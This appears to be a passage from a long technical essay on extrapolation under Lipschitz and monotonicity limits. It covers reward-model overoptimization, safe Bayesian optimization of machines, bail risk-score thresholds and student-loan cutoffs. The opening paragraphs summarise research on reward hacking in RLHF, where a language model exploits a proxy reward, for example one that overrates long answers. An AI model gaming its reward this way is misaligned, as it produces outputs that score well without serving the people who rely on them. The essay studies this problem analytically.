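The closest experiment with a Lipschitz constraint comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that penalizing steep slopes in the learned reward was crucial to stable training. The penalty was soft, and stable training doesn't mean that the learned reward scores unfamiliar behaviour correctly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, but it regularizes the language model being optimized, not the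 reward model.

That assumption requires a way to measure the distance between responses. If distance is based on spelling, L would have to be very large, because inserting "not" into a medical instruction barely changes the text but can turn good advice into bad. The 2026 paper suggests measuring distance in a language model's internal representation, where texts with similar meanings should be close together. The bound would then depend on whether that representation still separates good responses from bad ones when they are unlike the text the model was trained on.

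Building the limit into the network is also difficult at the scale of modern reward models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) enforced it in transformers with up to 145 million parameters, while the smallest proxy in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues had 600 million. One of the paper's transformers, with a Lipschitz constant below 10, reached 21% accuracy on internet text.

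For monotonicity, it is hard to find an input whose assumed direction stays correct under heavy optimization. Length is the obvious measurable candidate, but Gao and colleagues used it to illustrate the failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that adding a length correction to training did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

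Some alignment research uses "monotonicity" for a property of the training process. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) studies whether reporting that one response is better than another always raises the first response's score relative to the second's, and proves a local version of this for a broad class of models. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) develops a model with such a guarantee. A reward model could have this property and still overrate long answers.

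## Safe Bayesian optimization: using a Lipschitz constant to decide what may be tried

A developer who optimizes too hard against a reward model gets some bad answers and can go back, but an engineer tuning a physical machine can destroy it with one bad setting. The engineer wants to find the best setting by experiment without trying any whose safety measure falls below a threshold h. They start with only one or a few known safe settings, so every other trial involves some extrapolation. The lower limit of the envelope determines which experiments they may run.

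Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the controller of a four-rotor drone this way. They kept safety separate from performance because a controller that reacts strongly may follow its path closely on average but overshoot. One possible safety measure is the drone's smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. The first safe settings often come from simulation or experience and may perform poorly.

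### SafeOpt

Engineers use *Bayesian optimization* when each experiment takes a lot of time or money. An algorithm fits a model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the function's values at different settings as jointly normal random variables. A formula called the *kernel* gives the correlation between the values at any two settings, which is typically high when the settings are close together. The model uses the measurements to calculate a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at each setting x. σ(x) is small near settings already tried and larger further away.

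Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, a popular safe version, in 2015. In its original form, a single function f measures both performance and safety. Each round has four steps:

1. For every setting x, calculate a lower limit ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper limit u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x).
2. Add x to the safe set if some setting x′ already in the set satisfies ℓ(x′) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could be the best (their upper limit is at least as high as every lower limit in the set) and those that could enlarge the set (a value as high as u(x) there would admit a new setting).
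4. Of all these, try the one with the widest gap between its limits.

Step 2 uses the lower half of the envelope, with ℓ(x′) in place of a known value. If f never falls below its lower limits and L is at least the true Lipschitz constant, every setting in the safe set really is safe. The SafeOpt theorem guarantees, with a probability the user chooses (such as 99%), that the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting and approaches the best setting it can safely reach.

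That probability depends on β, the number of standard deviations between the mean and each limit. To calculate a valid β, the user needs a limit on the noise and an upper limit on the *RKHS norm* of f. The RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) is the family of functions that the kernel can generate. With a common kernel, these functions are sums of bumps of the same width, with different centres and heights, and the norm measures the combined size of the bumps. If the kernel has a peak of 1, one bump of height 3 has norm 3, and two bumps of heights 3 and 4, too far apart to overlap, have norm √(3² + 4²) = 5. The valid β is the limit on the norm plus a term for noise, so a norm limit of 10 puts ℓ(x) more than 10 standard deviations below the mean.

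### A number that engineers don't have

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Formulas that use the function's values at finitely many points generally give only lower bounds, just as the steepest slope between data points gives only a lower bound on L.

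As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants avoided the problem by replacing the valid β with a rule of thumb, typically a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4. The safety theorem then no longer applies. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) makes a similar criticism of most algorithms of this kind. The engineer can't find a good β by trial and error either, because the errors would be the accidents that β is supposed to prevent.

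To see how often β = 2 fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each. In 27% of the datasets on average, the function went outside the β = 2 limits somewhere. The data covered only a quarter of the range checked, so this was largely a test of extrapolation. The failure rate varied greatly between functions.

### The Lipschitz-only rule

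Fiedler and colleagues propose using the Gaussian process only to choose among safe settings, and not to decide which settings are safe. If the noise never exceeds E, the engineer may try x if some measurement y at an earlier setting x′ satisfies

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

The left-hand side is the lower limit on f(x) from the first section's envelope, corrected for noise. So if L and E are right, x is certain to be safe whatever kernel and β the engineer picks, though a poor choice of β can still waste trials.

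Suppose y = 5, E = 0.5, h = 2 and L = 1. The true value at x′ is at least 4.5, which is 2.5 above the threshold, so the engineer may try any setting within 2.5 of x′. If the true constant is 2, only settings within 1.25 are guaranteed to be safe. At a distance of 2.5, the value could be as low as −0.5.

Fiedler and colleagues compared this rule with SafeOpt on 100 functions with norm 10, running each method 10,000 times per function with 20 trials per run. They measured performance by how far the value at the final recommended setting had risen from the threshold towards the function's maximum.

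| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz-only rule | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

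The researchers had asked for 99% safety, which the theorem guarantees for every function. The average rate of unsafe runs with a norm limit of 2.5 looks acceptable by that standard, but an engineer has one machine, which may behave like the worst function. With the correct norm, SafeOpt was safe, but so cautious that almost a third of runs never started.

The proof already guaranteed the zeros for unsafe trials in the last row, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%. The performance is more informative. It was slightly better than SafeOpt's with β = 2 and clearly better than SafeOpt's with the correct norm. However, the functions had only one input, and the noise was small, which suits a rule that subtracts the full noise limit from every measurement. The researchers also haven't proved that the rule eventually finds a good setting. They suspect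 that it fails on some unusual functions, although they haven't come across one.

A badly chosen kernel can also make SafeOpt unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues tested a kernel whose correlations reached four times too far. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the overall rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function, but either is far above the intended 1%. The Lipschitz-only rule doesn't use the kernel to judge safety, so this mistake can't make it unsafe.

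In these experiments, E was twice the true noise limit. The proof doesn't require this, but doubling E prevents false alarms. Otherwise, noise alone can produce a reading below h for a setting whose true value is just above h, and an engineer might respond with a costly emergency stop.

### When L is too small

Suppose the true function is f(x) = 5 − 2x, so settings up to x = 1.5 are safe. The engineer measures exactly 5 at x = 0 and wrongly assumes L = 1. With E = 0.5 and h = 2 as before, the rule allows everything up to x = 2.5. The algorithm favours uncertain settings, which tend to be far from the data, so it may try x = 2.5 next, where f is 0.

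Smaller steps would give the engineer a chance to notice that L = 1 is wrong. Two measurements contradict L = 1 if they differ by more than the distance between their settings plus 2E, where 2E is 1 here. At x = 1.2 the function has fallen by 2.4, more than the 2.2 that L = 1 allows. If the readings are accurate, the engineer discovers the mistake there while still safe. But the published rule doesn't include this check, and it never removes a setting from the safe set, so x = 2.5 would stay in the set.

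The check also gives no warning if the function is flat at first and then drops steeply, which can happen with controllers. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a constant a at every time step. With a = 0.9999 the deviation shrinks towards zero, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. After 100,000 steps, a deviation that started at 1 has become $a^{100{,}000}$, which is practically zero for every a up to 0.999. An engineer who tested only those values would see a flat line, even though the slope at a = 1 is 100,000.

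Underestimating E causes similar trouble. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so an engineer might set E at two standard deviations. Over 20 trials, the chance that at least one reading is too high by more than E is then 37%. One such reading can admit an unsafe setting, because the rule accepts a setting if any single measurement supports it.

Overestimating L is safe but slows the search. Suppose f falls with a slope of 1 and the engineer always tries the furthest allowed setting. If readings are accurate and the current value is m above h + E, the next trial moves m/L further, and the margin shrinks to m(1 − 1/L). Reducing the margin from 2.5 to below 0.25 takes four trials with L = 2 and 22 with L = 10. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) reports this problem on a task with 25 yes-or-no inputs. Under one configuration, the method estimated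 too high an L, and its safe region never reached the true boundary.

An analyst with a fixed dataset can report results for several values of L, but an experimenter has to choose one before the next trial.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep a SafeOpt-style algorithm but estimate the RKHS norm from the measurements. In each round, their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data to within the noise and calculates the norm of each. It can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the next largest as its limit. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only raise the limit. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate gets tighter.

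The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the settings already tried. Functions often vary most sharply in unsafe areas, so a norm for the whole range can make the algorithm needlessly cautious.

The guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. But the true function is fixed, and the researchers choose how to generate the others. In their experiments, they place the bumps at random and draw most of the heights uniformly from −1 to 1. If a real machine responds more sharply than nearly all such functions, the estimated norm will be too low. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. An engineer who uses the method no longer has to guess the norm, but still has to trust that the random functions resemble the machine's true response.

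The guarantee is also weaker than most engineers would want. With the published settings, the norm estimate is high enough with probability 90%, and the limits built on it hold with probability 99%, so the guaranteed chance of a fully safe run is about 89%. Even this figure holds only with 99% confidence, because the random functions might be an unrepresentative sample.

In practice the method did better than that. The estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 test functions, but the researchers generated these in much the same way as the random functions, so the assumption nearly held by design. In a more independent test on hardware, the method tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced on a rotating arm, for 30 rounds without an unsafe trial. It also stayed safe on six simulated control tasks. On those tasks, SafeOpt often broke the safety limit when its guess for the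 norm was low and mostly explored too little when the guess was high.

Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the RKHS norm. That is fair if both have to be estimated from data, but an engineer may know without data how fast a machine's response can change, and hardly anybody knows an RKHS norm that way.

### Where an engineer's L comes from

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe's follow-up for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation, and says that practitioners have to judge the assumption case by case. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) says L can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the alternatives. However, such an estimate can miss a steeper stretch that nobody has sampled.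 The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) says that finding an upper limit on L "is not trivial" in practice.

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, used the rule to tune the steering controller of a real car, an Opel Astra that drove itself around a closed track at up to about 55 kilometres per hour. They measured safety in two ways on each lap. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path, and it had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways jolt, since fast turning would be a sign of unstable steering. They could try a new setting only if it passed the Lipschitz test for both measures.

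The researchers chose L from simulations and expert knowledge. For the distance from the path, they used L = 4 when tuning one parameter and L = 10 when tuning three, with each parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1. These values are quite restrictive. With L = 10 and the noise limit of 0.1 metres from their simulations, even a lap with no deviation would allow one parameter to move by only (2 − 0.1)/10, or 19% of its range.

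There were no safety violations in 15 trials with one parameter or 13 trials with three, and the best settings improved on the starting points by 70% and about 28%, respectively. These results show that the rule is practical, but they are weak evidence that L was high enough, because a run can stay safe by luck when L is too low. SafeOpt had no violations in the simulations either. Menn and colleagues tune on the real car because simulations differ from reality, and an L taken from a simulation may be wrong for the real car for the same reason.

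A communication fault during the drive also fed the algorithm some false readings. Menn and colleagues describe the method as robust to these readings, but a false reading can be off by more than E, in which case the proof no longer applies.

L doesn't have to bound every slope of f. Only declines in safety matter, so f may rise at any rate away from a measured setting. And if f has no jumps and every point on the straight line between two settings is also a possible setting, L only has to hold where settings are safe. This is because f must pass through h before a setting becomes unsafe, and only slopes in the safe region affect how soon that can happen. The engineer therefore needs to know how quickly the machine's safety can decline before it fails, not how violently it fails. This doesn't help much in the example from Tokmak and colleagues, because the deviation is already rising steeply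 when the system reaches the edge of stability.

### Safety measures that worsen in one direction

Sometimes the engineer also knows that raising one input never improves safety. The monotone envelope from the first section then applies, and only increases in that input count towards the distance. In the earlier example, with a reading of 5 at x′ = 4, the Lipschitz rule alone allows settings from 1.5 to 6.5. If safety never improves as x rises, every setting below 4 is also safe, whatever the value of L, so the engineer may try anything up to 6.5. That upper limit still depends on L, so monotonicity gives no protection against an underestimated L when the engineer increases x.

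Monotonicity helps more when there are inputs besides the monotone one. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, consider a drug whose toxicity rises with the dose and also depends on the patient's age. Without monotonicity, an algorithm can get stuck in one safe region because unsafe combinations of dose and age separate that region from another. If a dose of zero is safe at every age and toxicity rises continuously with the dose, the algorithm can start from zero at any age and work upwards, so it can reach every safe combination.

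For each age, their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the highest dose whose upper confidence limit on toxicity is within the threshold. It then tries the most uncertain of these age-dose combinations. This doesn't require L, but the safety proof requires a limit on the RKHS norm. In the main experiments, Losalka and Scarlett used a fixed β of 5 or 10 instead, so the proof doesn't cover those experiments.

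One experiment simulated a trial in which toxicity is $1/(1+e^{-5da})$ for dose d and age a, both on artificial scales, with a threshold of 0.9. The highest safe dose is then 0.44/a, so it halves when a doubles. M-SafeUCB followed this boundary closely without trying an unsafe dose. SafeOpt also stayed safe, even with an L that was two to five times too low, because this version uses only the confidence limits to determine which doses are safe. L only helps to identify trials that might enlarge the safe set, so the underestimate reduced performance but not safety. The result therefore doesn't show that a low L is harmless when L is used to decide which doses are safe.

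A drug's toxicity rises with the dose, but its benefit may not, especially when doctors combine drugs. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, therefore require only toxicity to be monotone. Their algorithm stops raising a dose when the possible gain in benefit is too small to matter. It calculates that gain from the fastest rate at which benefit can rise with the dose, $L_f$, and the slowest rate at which toxicity can rise, $L'_g$. If toxicity is at most $m$ below the safety threshold, even by the most optimistic estimate, the dose can rise by at most $m/L'_g$ before it becomes unsafe, and the benefit by at most $L_f\,m/L'_g$. With $m$ = 0.2, $L'_g$ = 0.5 and $L_f$ = 1, the benefit can rise by at most 0.4.

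A minimum slope is a stronger assumption than monotonicity because it rules out toxicity curves with flat sections. If the assumed minimum is too high, the algorithm may exclude the best dose, but this error won't cause it to try an unsafe one.

The assumption about direction is riskier. Losalka and Scarlett suggest a robot's speed as another input that can only reduce safety as it increases. That is plausible for many tasks, but a bicycle is hardest to balance at walking pace. If an engineer imposed this constraint on a self-balancing bicycle, one safe run at high speed would be enough for the monotone rule to classify every lower speed as safe, even speeds far from any they had tried.

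## Pretrial risk scores and eligibility cutoffs: choosing policies where no outcomes were observed

An engineer who tunes a machine by safe steps gets a new measurement from every trial, but a public agency that applies a fixed rule observes outcomes only under that rule. If a court recommends cash bail for every arrestee with a risk score of 4 or more, and for nobody else, its records never include anyone with a score of 5 who got the lenient recommendation. Deciding whether the cutoff should be 6 therefore requires extrapolation, however many years of records the court keeps.

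The usual methods for judging a new policy from old records rely on *overlap*, meaning that every kind of person had some chance of each treatment. If one in ten people with a score of 5 had received the lenient recommendation, an analyst could count each of them ten times to represent the whole group. Under a fixed rule that gives everyone with that score the strict recommendation, the records contain no outcomes for the lenient one.

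### Reporting a range

Economists often handle missing outcomes of this kind by reporting a range of possible values. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* if the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. Charles Manski introduced this approach to causal questions in 1990, using bounds that assume only that outcomes have a lowest and a highest possible value.

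Suppose half the people in a town took a job training course, and 70% of them found work, compared with 60% of the others. If everyone had taken the course, the employment rate would have been between 35%, if none of the others had found work, and 85%, if all of them had. If nobody had taken it, the rate would have been between 30% and 80%. The average effect of the course is therefore between −45 and +55 percentage points. With a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses similar limits for people who would get a treatment under a new policy that they never got under the old one.

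In *Monotone Treatment Response* (1997), Manski added the assumption that more treatment never lowers a person's outcome, without assuming anything about who gets which treatment. For each person, the method finds every response that fits the assumption and that person's observed treatment and outcome, then combines the results over the population.

In the example, anyone who took the course and found no work would not have found work without it either. Anyone who found work without the course would also have found it with the course. The effect is zero for these people, who make up 45% of the town. For the other 55% it could be zero or one, so the average effect is between 0 and +55 points. The upper limit is unchanged, and the lower limit is now zero only because of the assumption.

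The assumption adds more when treatment can take many values. If someone with 12 years of schooling earns $20 an hour, the assumption implies that they would earn at least $20 with 16 years and at most $20 with ten. As *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, everyone's wage, not only the wages of people with exactly 16 years of schooling, helps to limit what the average wage could be if everyone had 16 years.

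In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper (1998) tried the further assumption that average wages at a given level of schooling don't fall as some other observed trait rises. This assumption revealed little on its own, but they got fairly tight limits by combining it with monotone response and the assumption that people who choose more schooling would, on average, earn at least as much as others at any given level. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range, so that readers can see which one a conclusion depends on.

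### Lowering a cutoff for rent assistance

A Lipschitz limit can narrow the range from both sides. Suppose a city gives rent assistance to households with a need score of 5 or more and is considering a cutoff of 4 or 3. A year later, 80% of assisted households with a score of 5 are still in their homes, and 79% of those with a score of 6. Without assistance, the figures are 70% at a score of 4 and 72% at a score of 3. The city considers the cost of assisting a household worthwhile if it raises the chance of keeping the home by more than 4 points. (Ignore sampling error.)

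Nobody with a score of 4 has received assistance. If the success rate with assistance changes by at most L points per unit of need, that rate is between 80 − L and 80 + L at a score of 4. Subtracting the 70% who keep their homes without assistance and the cost of 4 points leaves a net gain between 6 − L and 6 + L. At a score of 3, which is two units from the nearest assisted household, the net gain is between 4 − 2L and 4 + 2L.

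| L (points per unit of need) | Net gain at a score of 4 | Net gain at a score of 3 | Cutoff with the best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 7 | 2 to 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | −2 to 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 to 11 | −6 to 14 | 4 |
| 8 | −2 to 14 | −12 to 20 | 5 (no change) |

The data are the same in every row. The smallest L consistent with them is 1, because the success rate with assistance differs by one point between scores of 5 and 6. As L rises, the city first excludes households with a score of 3 and then, once L exceeds 6, keeps its current rule.

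Assuming monotone response, meaning that assistance never causes a household to lose its home, would not change the city's choice in the last row. Under this assumption, the success rate with assistance is at least 70% at a score of 4 and at least 72% at a score of 3. With L = 8, the rate at a score of 4 is already at least 72%, so the worst net gain there stays at −2. At a score of 3, the worst net gain improves from −12 to −4, which is still a loss.

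A different monotonicity assumption would guarantee a net gain for any L. If assisted households with less need do at least as well as those with more, the rate at a score of 4 is at least 80% and the net gain is at least 6. But this assumption could fail for the same reason as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. If caseworkers watch the neediest households more closely, those households may do better than slightly less needy ones.

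### A flag for violent crime

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, can receive a computed risk assessment when they decide whether to require cash bail before trial. It includes a flag for new violent crime, which is raised when a defendant's points for current charges and past convictions total four or more. The flag automatically triggers a recommendation for cash bail with maximum supervision. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the data support a different threshold.

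The data come from a trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases before a single judge. The researchers randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, but not its contents. The judge saw it in 948 cases. The trial therefore measures the effect of showing the judge an unflagged assessment for arrestees with up to three points, and a flagged one for those with four to six. No arrestee with five points had an unflagged assessment.

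Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that each of these effects changes by a limited amount per point. They limit the effects rather than the crime rates because the effects of a recommendation often vary much less between people than underlying risk does. To set the limits, they take the largest difference between neighbouring estimates (0.016 for assessments without a flag and 0.433 for those with one) and multiply both by a factor C between 1 and 10.

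The value of a threshold also depends on how bad a flag is compared with a violent crime. The study gives each flag a cost of 1 and each new violent crime a cost of u, and leaves the choice of u to policymakers and the communities affected. For each threshold, the method calculates the lowest value that the data and the Lipschitz limits allow, then picks the threshold for which this is highest. This is called a *maximin* choice. It can't do worse than the existing rule if the limits are right:

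1. The records show how the existing rule performs, so its worst-case value is its true value.
2. The existing rule is one of the options, so the chosen rule's worst-case value is at least as high.
3. The chosen rule's true value is at least its worst-case value, and therefore at least the value of the existing rule.

With limited data, the existing rule's outcomes are uncertain too. Ben-Michael and colleagues account for this by widening the limits with an 80% confidence band. The guarantee then holds with a probability of roughly 80%, apart from a further sampling error that shrinks with more cases.

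For u up to 7, the method recommended raising the threshold to at least six points, even with C = 10. A threshold of six would remove 95% of the flags. For larger u, the recommendation depended on C. With C = 3, the method kept the existing threshold once u reached 13. For comparison, Ben-Michael and colleagues cite a survey in which half the respondents rated being assaulted as bad as between five days and six months in detention, which is between one-sixth and six times as bad as a month in detention. They add that a larger figure may be appropriate for u, because it compares a crime with a flag and not with detention.

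The recommendation fits the trial results. For arrestees with five points, seeing the assessment increased the judge's use of cash bail by over 30 percentage points, without a meaningful fall in violent crime. At four points, it had little effect on the judge's decisions. Violent crime fell only at six points.

### How much the constants decide

The recommendation at C = 10 may depend on noise. Removing a flag is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a new violent crime by less than 1/u, which is 14 percentage points when u = 7. With C = 10, the effect of an unflagged assessment can change by 16 percentage points between three and four points on the scale, which is more than that limit. The method can therefore recommend removing the flags only if, in the trial's estimates, flagged assessments led to more violent crime than unflagged ones. But Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the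 effects below six points as not meaningful.

The other constant, 0.433, comes from the jump between five and six points. Raising the threshold to six removes 95% of the flags, so only about one flagged arrestee in 20 had six points. At most 347 arrestees were flagged, because the other 1,544 went through a part of the system reserved for unflagged cases. The jump therefore depends on about 20 people at most, divided between cases where the judge saw the assessment and cases where the judge didn't.

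With a limit that loose, we can learn almost nothing from the data about how a flag would affect someone with three points. The method could therefore hardly have selected a lower threshold, even if flagging more people would have prevented many crimes.

This analysis also assigns the cost to the flag, although the judge's decision is what matters to an arrestee. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* assigns the cost to cash bail instead. It lets the points for each risk factor vary and replaces the Lipschitz limit with an assumption that the factors' effects add up. This analysis found no change to the flag that reliably improved on the existing rule. The study also kept the existing rules for the scores that predict missed court dates and new crimes of any kind. Those scores have six levels each, so each level appears in the records for only a narrow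 set of arrestees.

An analyst could instead fit a curve to the known outcomes and extrapolate it beyond the cutoff. The *Supplemental Appendix* tests this in simulations with scores from 0 to 9 and an existing cutoff of 5. On average, the policy based on the fitted curves did much worse than the existing rule, while the Lipschitz method improved on the rule even when its constants were half the estimated values. The fitted curves were a weak comparison, though, because each was a fourth-degree polynomial with five parameters for five observed scores, so it could fit the noise and swing widely outside the data.

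### Different cutoffs in 23 departments

Sometimes an agency applies different cutoffs in different places, so people one office turned away resemble people another office accepted. Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2026), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, use this variation to study a Colombian student loan programme. Applicants receive a rank from 1 (best) to 1,000 on a national exam. In 2010 each department (region) had its own cutoff, from rank 559 in the strictest to 828 in the most generous. The outcome is whether the applicant enrolled in higher education.

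Suppose department A accepts ranks up to 600 and department B accepts ranks up to 800. The analyst wants to know how many of A's applicants at rank 700 would enrol if they were eligible. In B, 75% of eligible applicants at that rank enrol. At rank 600, where both departments have eligible applicants, A's enrolment rate is 5 percentage points below B's. If the gap is the same at rank 700, 70% of A's applicants at that rank would enrol.

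The Lipschitz assumption allows the gap to change by at most λ per rank. With λ = 0.0002, the gap can change by up to 2 percentage points over 100 ranks, so the answer is between 68% and 72%. Enrolment itself can vary arbitrarily steeply with rank, as long as it varies similarly in both departments. Setting λ = 0 makes the gap constant, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

Each pair of departments needs one λ for eligible applicants and another for ineligible ones. The 23 departments form 23 × 22/2 = 253 pairs, so there are 506 constants. That is too many to choose by judgement, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a baseline for each one from the slope of the gap at the last rank where both departments have applicants with the same eligibility. They then multiply all 506 baselines by a single number M, which they vary from 0 to 4, and see how the recommendation changes.

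With M = 1, the method's recommendations for 11,635 applicants were:

| Policy | Estimated worst-case enrolment | Extra enrolments, at least | Eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cutoffs | 79.44% | – | 8,971 |
| New cutoffs, no further restriction | 80.14% | 82 | 9,260 |
| New cutoffs, no more eligible applicants in total | 79.74% | 34 | 8,971 |
| New cutoffs, departments in the same order of strictness | 80.01% | 67 | 9,300 |

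The unrestricted policy gained the most, and made the most extra applicants eligible, when M was 0. As M rose, the gain and the number of extra applicants fell gradually, and the cutoffs moved back towards the existing ones. No new cutoff could lie outside the range from 559 to 828, because no department's records include the missing outcome beyond that range.

These gains are small. They are also less protected against noise than the Dane County results, because Zhang and colleagues use their best estimates of the gaps without widening the limits for sampling error. However, their main method uses only one comparison department at each rank, so its limits can be looser than necessary. Combining all the comparisons and keeping the tightest limits, as an envelope does, raised the worst-case enrolment of the same unrestricted policy by 0.42 percentage points.

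Varying M is also a weaker test than it seems, because the baselines differ so much. The median baseline is 0.0051 per rank, which restricts very little because it lets the gap between two departments change by 51 percentage points over 100 ranks. The smallest is 0.0000041 per rank, which allows a change of only 0.1 points over the whole range of cutoffs, or 0.4 points with M = 4. For such a pair, the analysis practically assumes parallel trends at every M, because the estimated slope happened to be near zero at one rank.

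Choosing the policy with the best worst case also favours changes in departments with small constants, some of which will be small by chance. Best-of-n sampling similarly favours responses that the reward model overrates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't account for estimating the constants from the same data. A harder test would set a minimum for every λ as well as vary M.

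### What the caution protects

Falling back on the existing rule protects an agency from making things worse on average, as measured by its own costs and benefits, but it doesn't protect every group. The Colombian policy that kept the total number of eligible applicants fixed moved 49 places between departments, raising eligibility in eight and lowering it in eleven. The largest cuts were in Huila, Sucre and Putumayo, where higher education coverage in 2010 was 26%, 17% and 12%. Two of the three largest gains were in Santander and Quindío, where it was about 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a loan may be more likely to lead to enrolment where there are more places to study, although the third large gain was in Cauca, where coverage was much lower. An official who wanted to widen access might reject this policy even if it raised total enrolment.

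The caution also favours whatever rule came first. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of strong evidence for change doesn't make the existing rule desirable. If the rent-assistance cutoff had started at 4, the records would include assisted households at that score, and the city could compare them with unassisted ones at a score of 3. With L = 8 and a cutoff of 5, the city refuses to assist households with a score of 4, although the net gain from assisting them could be anything from −2 to 14.

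A city that cared about missed benefits could use *minimax regret*, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. For those households, offering assistance could be up to 2 points worse than withholding it, while withholding it could be up to 14 points worse than offering it, so minimax regret favours assistance. But it gives up the guarantee, and if the true gain is −2 points, the city has made things worse. That risk may be acceptable for rent assistance but not for a change that could lead to violent crime.

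An agency needs outcomes from the other side of the cutoff to narrow the part of the range that comes from L. It can get them by randomizing treatment for people close to the cutoff or by moving the cutoff slightly. If officials consider randomizing unethical or impractical, they can still make a small move that passes the worst-case test and use the resulting data for the next decision.

### Whether a treatment can do harm

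Assuming a monotone response is attractive because it requires no constant. *Supercompliers* (2022) lists the standard examples: demand doesn't rise with price, schooling doesn't lower wages, and job training doesn't lower employment. It adds that the assumption's plausibility depends on context and that researchers should test it.

Manski's version of the assumption applies to each person, so it is much stronger than a claim about averages. A six-month course may help most participants and still violate the assumption by keeping one of them from a job they would have found by searching. A trial in which average employment fell would refute the assumption, but a rise would not confirm it, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the course.

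The assumption is most plausible when treatment only adds an option. An applicant who becomes eligible for a student loan can decline it, so eligibility is unlikely to stop anyone from enrolling. The assumption is less plausible for the same applicant's wealth ten years later, since some borrowers don't graduate and still have to repay.

For bail, the assumption would be that flagging an arrestee never causes a violent crime. Detention prevents crimes outside jail while it lasts, but someone who loses a job while raising bail may be more likely to offend after release. The flag also has an effect only through the judge's decision, and a judge might discount a warning that appears too often.

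Even if the assumption were true, it couldn't justify raising the Dane County threshold. It would imply that removing a flag never prevents a violent crime, but it wouldn't limit how many more crimes removing flags might cause. The case for a higher threshold depends on that number being small. The limit on it comes from the Lipschitz constant of 0.016, which Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated from arrestees with three points or fewer.

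## Physical simulators: accurate extrapolation where the Lipschitz bound is too loose

Engineers often train a network to imitate a slow physical simulation so that they can try thousands of designs quickly. They can check the network's prediction for any input by running the simulation, even far outside the training range. Researchers can therefore measure how well the network extrapolates and compare its error with what a Lipschitz bound allows.

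### From single points to distributions

The error bound in the first section covers one input at a time. To bound the average error over all the inputs that a model meets in use, we need a distance between two distributions. Picture the training distribution P as a pile of sand, and the distribution in use Q as a second pile with a different shape. The *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance that the grains travel under the cheapest plan for turning the first pile into the second:

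$$W(P,Q) = \inf\, \mathbb{E}\,\|X-X'\|,$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a training input X with an input in use X′. The bound on average error then takes three steps:

1. For any pair, the error at X′ is at most the error at X plus $(\hat L + L)\,\|X-X'\|$. This is the pointwise bound.
2. Averaging over all pairs gives the average error in use on the left, and the average error on the training distribution plus $(\hat L + L)$ times the average distance on the right.
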